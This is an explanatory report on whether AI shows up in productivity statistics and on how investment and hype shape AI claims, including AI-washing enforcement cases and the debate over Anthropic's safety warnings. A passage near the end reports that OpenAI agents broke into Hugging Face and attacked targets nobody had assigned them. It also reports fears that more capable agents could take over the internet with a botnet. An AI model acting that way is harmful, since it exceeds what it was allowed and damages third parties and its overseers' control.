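Economists can look for AI's benefits by measuring what companies and countries produce. If AI saves enough time on enough work, productivity, or output per hour worked, should grow faster. By late 2026, the effect of AI was easy to see in investment figures, but economists still struggled to find it in productivity figures.

### Acemoglu's calculation

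Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who expected small gains in Goldman Sachs's 2024 report, had worked out his estimate that spring, a few months before he won a Nobel prize. He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. This rises when an economy gets more from the same workers and equipment, not when firms simply buy more machines. His formula multiplies two numbers:

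*gain in total factor productivity* = *share of tasks affected* × *average cost saving on those tasks*

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, and cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. For every $100 of output, AI would help with $4.60 worth of work and make that work 66 cents cheaper.

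Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy, using research that classified thousands of tasks by how much of each one AI could do. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of that, which gives the 4.6%. For the saving, he averaged two early experiments. In one, people wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT, and in the other, customer service staff resolved 14% more cases, for an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, which brings the total saving down to 14.4%.

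The 23% figure is the weakest part. It reduces the result by more than three quarters, but it comes from a study of whether image-recognition software would pay for itself, not a study of language models.

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55%, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He argues that most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He thinks very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence.

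Acemoglu's formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out a drug nobody could have designed before, or a service nobody could have afforded. He accepts that such "new tasks" are the real route to large gains, though he thinks some new uses of AI will be harmful.

### Larger numbers from similar sums

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied Acemoglu's method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and got a larger estimate, mainly by interpreting the classification of tasks differently. One of its five grades covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. The researchers who made the classification scored that grade 0.5 for some comparisons. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and he excluded those tasks because he counted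 only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon included them, assuming AI could do 70% of each, the middle of the range, and also gave more weight to the next grade up. These changes doubled the share of the economy open to AI, from 20% to 40%.

Arnon kept the 23% figure, so AI would affect just under 10% of output, rising to about 15% over two decades. He assumed that AI would cut labour costs on the affected tasks by 25% at first and 40% eventually, and that firms would adopt it about as they had adopted earlier technologies. Productivity and GDP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The 2035 figure is more than twice Acemoglu's estimate for the first decade, but the difference would be hard to notice in a single year.

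Goldman Sachs expects a much larger gain. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the bank's economists thought AI could automate 25% of all working hours and raise labour productivity by 15%. Productivity would rise by 15% if AI freed 13% of all working hours and people spent them on equally valuable work (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). On Acemoglu's inputs, AI saves only about 1.2% of the wage bill (4.6% × 27%). The two results don't measure quite the same thing, because Goldman's includes the effect of extra equipment and assumes that firms have finished adopting AI. But most of the gap comes from how much work the bank thinks AI will take over, and from its assumption that displaced workers will find other productive work and so keep adding to output.

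Goldman Sachs also came to expect slower gains from AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the bank's March 2023 estimate as 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. In a later forecast, the bank expected AI to have a measurable effect on American GDP from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034. If that forecast is right, the GDP data should not show much effect yet.

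According to *AI Economics* (2026), similar arithmetic gives 0.06 percentage points of extra growth a year with Acemoglu's numbers and 0.7 to 1.8 with Anthropic's. Anthropic based its numbers on people's conversations with Claude, and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without its help. This evidence is far more recent than Acemoglu's, but it leaves out the time people spend checking answers after the conversation ends.

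Forecasts of economic growth with AI differ widely. Balsinde (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, summarises a talk in which the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom compared Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% growth a year with Acemoglu's of half a percent over a decade. At 10% a year, an economy would be 2.6 times as large after ten years.

Most specialists are much closer to Acemoglu. For its working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, against 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. Even when the institute asked respondents to imagine that AI would outperform humans at most mental and physical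 tasks by 2030, the forecast was 3.3% growth in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). So these forecasters disagree with Amodei about how very capable AI would affect an economy, and better models alone would not settle that disagreement.

Even so, the median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years in a regular survey of professional forecasters rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* The extra half a percentage point a year would add about 5% to productivity over ten years, several times Acemoglu's figure, though AI may not be the only reason the forecast rose.

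### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their own firms. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A revised version of the paper gives the share reporting no effect as nine in ten. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the paper's publisher, the American research body NBER, gives the average productivity gain as 0.29%.

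Light use would explain much of this, as it did for the 2024 figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees for about 1.8. Even if AI doubled their output in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 5%. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so it also largely missed the past year's rapid growth in the use of AI agents.

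Executives had little reason to exaggerate in this survey, since they were unpaid and their answers stayed private. The organisers had also compared the executives' forecasts of their own sales with what the firms later sold, and found them close (Balsinde's summary of Bloom's talk). But an executive can forecast sales well without knowing how much of them to credit to AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect even on their own work.

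The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen so far, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a 2.3% gain in productivity, while American employees expected 0.9% and thought AI would add jobs. Firms sound even more optimistic when they speak to investors. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which 374 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on calls with investors, most of them in wholly positive terms. These companies are much larger than the typical firm in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, so they may have gained more, but they were also speaking to people who might buy their shares.

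Some uses of AI do raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman had found no meaningful link between productivity and AI adoption across the economy, but a median gain of around 30% at companies that had measured AI's effect on customer support and software development.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In the summer of 2025, Project NANDA, a group at MIT, reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Headlines turned this into a claim that 95% of AI pilot projects fail. A year later, Rogelberg (2026) was still quoting the study in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, calling it "seminal and controversial".

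The 5% that succeeded had put a custom-built AI tool into regular use, with a marked effect on productivity or profit. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools and 20% had run a pilot. So a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded by this definition, and most of the other 95% had never run one. More organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The evidence was also thin. NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences and read public descriptions of about 300 projects. They relied on what people told them about profits instead of company accounts, and warned that the figures were only roughly right. The group also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended tools that learn and act like agents. Critics of AI can cite the survey by Yotzov and colleagues instead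 of the 95% figure. It supports a similar conclusion about returns so far and has a much better sample.

AI projects can be slow to produce returns even when they work, as happened at Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI to process insurance claims. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, found that Ricoh spent about $500,000 on consultants and $200,000 a month on AI fees, which made the work three times as expensive as doing it by hand. Ricoh cut the staff from 44 to 39. The division eventually became three times as productive, according to Rogelberg's July article. The fees came to $2.4 million a year, or $480,000 for each job removed, so Ricoh could profit only if it had many more claims to process or if the fees fell.

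### Profits outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign that profit margins were rising outside the technology industry (*AI*, 30 June 2026). Margins at the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, rose from about 15% in early 2023 to 25% in early 2026, while those of the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stayed at around 10% (figures from Rogelberg's July article). Slok expects gains from AI to come slowly because most industries have to reorganise first, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. If the gains take five years and investors have priced in five months, he expects share prices to fall sharply.

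Slok's evidence is useful to investors but is a weaker guide to whether AI helps anyone. An imaginary insurer that takes in $100 and spends $90 has a margin of 10%. If AI cuts costs to $80 for the insurer and its rivals, competition for customers may lower the price to about $89, which brings the margin back to about 10%. Slok's chart would show no change, though customers would be paying 11% less. He also writes that the value of AI companies "rests entirely" on margins rising elsewhere. That is too strong, because insurers may have to keep buying AI to match their rivals' prices, so AI companies could do well while insurers' margins stay flat.

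Employees may also keep the time AI saves them. Rogelberg's July article describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 workers, in which 42% said regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week. Half said they were not using the freed time for more strategic work, and most had received little or no guidance on how to use it. At home, a Stanford study of 200,000 American households estimated that generative AI made online chores such as job hunting and travel planning 76% to 176% more efficient, and people spent the saved time with friends or watching television. This benefits them, but it doesn't appear in company profits or GDP.

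### The national figures

American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9% over the three months, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, so the 2.1% rise over the full year, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

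US GDP grew at a 3.4% annual rate, the fastest in a year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%. That spending is evidence of demand for AI but not of its benefits, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre proves useful.

Chip imports also offset much of the spending's effect on GDP. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending by consumers, firms and governments, add exports and subtract imports. If an American company buys $10 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and GDP doesn't change. The chips add to GDP only later, when the company sells something it made with them. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, adjusted for imports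 and found that AI-related spending had still added meaningfully to growth since the start of 2025. The net effect varied widely between quarters because surges in imports cancelled much of the investment.

Productivity growth has been healthy since the pandemic, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper written mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that the pickup probably came from things that happened before generative AI spread. They found that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, but they think large and lasting effects are likely, and cite the Navier–Stokes result among the signs that AI is already speeding up research.

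The clearest sign of AI in the national figures is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. In the whole economy it grew by 2.17%, compared with an average of 1.22%. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. The sector's extra six points of growth would therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker, nearly half of the national increase over the average.

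By that rough calculation, the sector matters more than its headcount suggests, but this doesn't show that AI is making the sector's customers more productive. The sector includes companies that run data centres and sell software, so some of the growth probably comes from selling AI rather than using it. The official accounts can't separate the two because they have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* explains. In that paper's main model, AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

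### Delay or absence

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had bought computers for years, while American productivity growth had fallen from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Growth then picked up by about 1.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2005, according to Rogelberg's April article, and optimists about AI expect something similar.

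In 2021, Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues offered an explanation called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year. To use a new technology well, the firm takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign procedures and train the others. Output falls to $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. The improved procedures are valuable too, but statisticians don't count them as output. The next year, all 100 workers use the new procedures and produce $11.5 million, so measured productivity is 15% above where it started. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs past its starting point, like a J.

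Some forecasters think the climb in productivity has begun. Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity rose by 2.7% in 2025, and Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that the country was moving from investment into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it. *The Economist*, in an article reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, was sceptical. Brynjolfsson's case relied on output growing while hiring slowed, but the gap between output growth and employment growth has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. Official figures show productivity rising by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which gives no sign that the gains are growing.

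Goldman's Elsie Peng estimates that results in the computer era got worse for four years and then stayed flat for another four, Fortune (2026) reported in July. If the same pattern began with ChatGPT, the flat period would last until late 2030. But that date depends on the starting point chosen for the comparison, and computers had been in offices long before the productivity figures improved.

People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure, so the theory needs a test. It also fits recent data awkwardly, because it predicts a dip in productivity, and American productivity has grown steadily since the pandemic. Other causes of growth could be hiding a dip, but an unobserved dip isn't evidence for the theory.

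If the gains are merely delayed, the firms that reorganised earliest should be the first to outperform similar firms. Researchers could return to the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, whose executives in effect predicted a 1.4% gain by about January 2029, and check whether heavy users of AI had outperformed light users. Productivity should also grow faster in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues found faster growth in information, finance and professional services than in construction, transport and hospitality, but the trends in the three groups of industries they tracked had stayed fairly steady. The exposed industries might have grown faster even without AI, so a widening gap in growth rates would be more useful evidence.

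How much people use AI also matters. The delay theory would be much harder to defend if workers used AI for ten hours a week for several years and the heaviest users still did no better than their rivals. But if executives are still using it for only an hour and a half a week, the lack of a national gain will be weak evidence about what AI could do.

### Young workers

AI's effects might appear in employment before they appear in productivity, since a firm can stop hiring long before it finishes reorganising. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same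 occupations had held steady or grown. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

A rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms stopped hiring after taking on too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm would not count as an effect of AI. They got a similar result when they left out technology firms. Their comparison can't rule out a shock that makes firms cut junior jobs in particular.

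*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank and colleagues, found from unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Using LinkedIn profiles, they also found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were entering those occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates. Something other than chatbots must have started the decline. AI may still have deepened it later, but a before-and-after comparison that begins in late 2022 would attribute the effects of both causes to AI.

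Other evidence is mixed. Arnon found that employment in jobs that AI could do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021, but these were only about 1% of all jobs. The paper on the official industry accounts associated AI with a shift towards younger workers, the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of firms using AI used it to assist with tasks and only 2% reported cutting jobs. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and judged it inconclusive, and considered claims of harm to particular groups premature.

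New graduates can be harmed even when firms lay off few people, because firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected about two thirds of their job reductions to come that way. Researchers could separate AI's effect from the older decline by comparing how many beginners were hired over time at firms that adopted AI and at similar firms that didn't.

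Some firms have decided that they need beginners. IBM, which cut thousands of jobs in 2025, said in 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, argued that a company that stops hiring juniors will later run short of middle managers. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well.

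## How money and hype cycles shape claims about AI

In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, while economists could still barely find AI's effects in national productivity figures. Both can be true because investors pay for the profits they expect. But this gives everyone whose income depends on those expectations a reason to raise them.

### Who gains from a bold claim

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, knowing that most will fail and hoping that one or two will become enormous. Suppose one founder offers a 60% chance of building a company worth $30 million, an expected value of $18 million. Another offers a 1% chance of building one worth $2 billion, an expected value of $20 million. If the second founder persuades investors that the chance is 2%, their estimate of the expected value doubles to $40 million. The company will probably fail in either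 case, and its failure won't show which percentage was right.

Companies can recover from failure more easily when their promises are vague than when they are precise. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin, where a product that doesn't work is hard to explain away. A company that promises general intelligence can switch to another product or set a later date. He adds that hype makes an opportunity seem about to close, so investors rush to commit before checking the claims.

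Executives at large companies have a similar fear, because a mistake the whole industry made is easier to excuse than holding back while rivals succeed. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that the risk of spending too little was greater. By late October 2026 Meta and four other companies had promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to The Next Web, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

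Researchers gain attention, grants and jobs from striking results. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) puts much of the responsibility for AI hype on them. It defines a claim about performance as hype unless sound research or theory supports it, and counts an experiment as support only if its results hold outside the original setting. By that standard, it was hype to present a score on SWE-bench Verified as the share of real bug reports that AI could resolve, even though the score was accurate. Journalists and commentators also benefit from attention, whether they criticise AI or promote it.

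### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It had expected to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the price rose on the first day of trading and that the sale broke the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company plans to go public in 2027, or sooner if its growth holds up (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

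Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). At that rate it would take in about $44 billion in a year, so the IPO price valued the company at roughly 34 times yearly revenue. That multiple is probably a little too high, because revenue was growing so fast that autumn sales were probably well above the nine-month average. Still, the price makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing for years.

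The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, a figure critics could easily misuse. Anthropic didn't spend $104 billion more than it earned. Most of the loss came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and the company can record the increase as a loss.

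Before the sale, Anthropic told investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. This is an estimate of the work that AI might do, not a forecast of sales, and nobody can disprove it soon. Some professional investors doubted the price. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that it was "too rich for our tastes", because nobody knew how large the market was or how well Anthropic could keep competitors out.

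### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Google and Nvidia, which supply computing power or chips to AI companies, were among seven partners that agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the same price. Critics call such deals circular investment, because the AI company can use a supplier's money to buy the supplier's products. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic, in turn, committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips.

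Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, and owns shares that cost it $10 billion. But it has $4 billion less cash than before. If the AI company finds paying customers, the shares may be a good investment. If it doesn't, the chip maker has lost $4 billion, and other investors couldn't tell from its sales whether anyone else wanted the chips.

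These deals are a reason to look beyond the suppliers' sales to the final customers. Anthropic has many, and the seven partners supplied only about a quarter of the money raised in November. But some of its customers are young companies that spend investors' money on AI, so part of the $33.2 billion also depends on investors staying hopeful.

### The November survey of fund managers

Between 6 and 12 November, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers who together manage $461 billion. A record net 38% said companies were overinvesting, according to Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026), a Bloomberg report in an Emirati newspaper. "Net" means the share who thought companies were investing too much minus the share who thought they were investing too little. The question covered capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres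 and chips) by companies in general, so Al Bayan's headline went slightly further than the survey by applying the figure to AI alone.

*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% of the managers surveyed expected at least one of the companies that run the largest data centres to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. It also reports that 38% thought these companies' bonds were the most likely source of the next lending crisis. The bank's strategist, Michael Hartnett, concluded that investors wanted companies to pause their AI spending.

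The managers had already acted on some of this. In October, the share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark index was 37 percentage points higher than the share holding less. In November the gap fell to 12 points, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006. But more managers were still above the benchmark than below it, and only 3% expected a recession.

The survey is evidence about expected returns, not about capability. It is more persuasive than most criticism of AI's returns because many of the managers surveyed own the shares and would profit if other people stayed enthusiastic. They could still be wrong, and in the same month Goldman Sachs analysts expected the S&P 500 to rise by 17% in a year.

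### Promises that attract the means to keep them

Sociologists of technology have a less cynical account of why people make large promises. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product exists, when its makers cannot yet demonstrate its value but still have to attract investment. Few people would fund a ten-year project if its leaders said only that it might work. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), written by the editors of a special journal issue on the subject, treats expectations as things that change what people do, not only as forecasts that turn out right or wrong.

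Harro van Lente, one of the four editors, had described the process in the early 1990s. Researchers first say what a technology could do. If funders believe them, the researchers get money, staff and time, but must then deliver what they promised. Rivals then have to join in or risk falling behind in a field that everyone else is funding. The usual example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies planned their products around the forecast and their suppliers built machines to meet it, which helped make it come true.

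Similarly, investors who believed AI companies' claims in 2023 and 2024 paid for the computers and staff behind the models that proved theorems in 2026. So a critic who shows that a claim went beyond the evidence at the time has shown that it was hype, but not that it will turn out false.

However, investment only helps where progress is possible. More money would not have helped contestants in the Fragile Families Challenge predict which families would face eviction, because the records did not contain the answer. Nor can it shorten a drug trial that has to wait for a slow disease to progress. Moore's law held for decades because engineers kept finding ways to make components smaller, and they got the budget to look because people believed the trend would continue. Investors' enthusiasm is not evidence that AI's medical promises can be met in the same way, because that depends on biology.

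Other fields have promised more than they delivered. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, names stem cells and nanotechnology among the fields that have relied on visionary claims. It says that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people assume that disappointment with a new technology is only a stage because of the "hype cycle", a chart that the analyst Jackie Fenn drew for the consultancy Gartner in 1995. In the chart, a breakthrough attracts publicity and expectations climb to a peak, then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects fail. Companies that survive improve their products, and the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity" as ordinary users adopt it.

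The chart describes some technologies well, but few follow it all the way. In 2024 *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to wide use. It also found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same set, about 50 technologies in every 100 fall into the trough, 30 stay there and 20 recover. The other 50 never have a trough, and many of them spread steadily.

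The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts since 2000 and found that few technologies moved through the stages in order, and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones early on. More recently, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) showed that people influencing one another's expectations could produce the whole curve, including the recovery, whether or not the technology improved. So a recovery in enthusiasm doesn't prove that a product has matured.

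Generative AI fits the chart badly. Gartner put it at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025, but the leading AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025 and even faster in 2026. The chart tracks expectations, not sales, so Gartner may have been right that many firms were disappointed. But an investor who read "trough" as falling demand would have made an expensive mistake. Optimists also misuse the chart when they treat today's disappointment as a sign of coming success, since most technologies in the trough stay there, by *The Economist*'s count.

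### AI washing

Some claims about AI are already false when people make them. "AI washing" means claiming that a product or company uses AI when it doesn't, or that it uses better AI than it does. Regulators can punish AI washing because investigators can check what the product did.

Nate, a shopping app, offered to complete a purchase on any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this with human help only in unusual cases, and he raised more than $42 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with two counts of fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. They said that the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and that hundreds of contractors, many of them in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand. They also accused him of hiding the true rate from employees by calling it a trade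 secret. The company ran out of money in 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

In its first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two small investment advisers. Delphia said its AI learned from clients' data, including their social media and spending, to predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia had never built such a system and kept advertising one after admitting this to the agency's examiners. Delphia paid $225,000. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser but could not support the claim, and it paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

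Presto Automation was publicly traded, so ordinary investors could lose money on its claims. It told them its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for staff to take orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that most orders had needed human help. It ordered Presto not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, partly because the company was in financial trouble.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has acted against companies over claims they made to customers about AI products. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's and had no lawyers of its own to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects text written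 by AI. When the FTC had the tool tested on general writing, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Workado paid nothing, but in 2025 it had to stop making the claim and tell its customers about the case.

Most of these penalties were small. DoNotPay's was less than a thousandth of the company's 2021 valuation of $210 million. A fine of that size won't deter a founder who expects to gain millions from an exaggeration and thinks detection is unlikely. Prison is a stronger threat, but prosecutors have to prove that a person lied on purpose.

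Regulators can do little about most of the larger promises. Nate's claim was about what its software did, but a forecast that AI will cure cancer in ten years is an opinion about the future, and it is hard to prosecute someone for an opinion they believe. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not those made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. This may be one reason Anthropic's founders wrote to investors about "potentially" curing diseases that Amodei, in the video, expected to become relics of the past.

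### Warnings as advertising

A company can also impress people by warning that its product is dangerous. In a 2021 essay, the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, in the words of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), "both needs and feeds on hype". One of his targets was writing about social media. The platforms boasted to advertisers that they could steer people's behaviour, and these writers called that sinister without asking whether it was true.

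Criti-hype can lead to worse laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of software marketed as able to read emotions from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law based on this fear might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. The law would also support the makers' claim that the software works. An objection that the software cannot read emotions reliably would apply to every use.

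The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns Anthropic, whose leaders warn about AI more than most. On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow AI progress without halting it. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

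Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees, and Anthropic would do this even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak models of the time. He believes they could learn more from today's models, so an extra year or two would be worth having.

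In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls "existential risk" Anthropic's real marketing department. He points to three events that happened within days of each other. An Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030, the company published a report on the misuse of Claude, and Amodei published an essay. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within hours. Quartz made a milder version of the point about an essay Amodei published in January 2026, saying it could also be read as a positioning statement.

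A warning could help Anthropic by suggesting to investors that its models are powerful and to cautious business customers that the company is responsible. Safety rules modelled on its own practices would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, and slowing the race would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that every one of the proposals benefits Anthropic, which was then winning. But he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares.

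Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, and it holds even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors and enforce the requirement with heavy fines. Karpf argues that outsiders who work beside Anthropic's staff, doing similar work for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if AI's funders pay them well, they aren't independent. METR's recent assessment partly supports him, because Anthropic could redact the evidence that METR found most informative. A legal duty to publish that evidence, or to show it to a regulator, would address the problem better than a voluntary promise.

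The theory that the warnings are marketing has weaknesses. The warnings carry risks for Anthropic, because a frightened public may demand rules the company doesn't want, and a real slowdown would hurt a company whose share price depends on growth. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he expects. Sincerity is hard to judge from prose. Actions that cost the company money, such as delaying a profitable model, would be better evidence of it than a commitment to do what the company was already starting to do.

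Hinton and others with no AI company to promote give similar warnings. They have their own interests, such as reputation, research grants or shares from an old job, but they don't all gain from the same conclusion the way a company's executives do.

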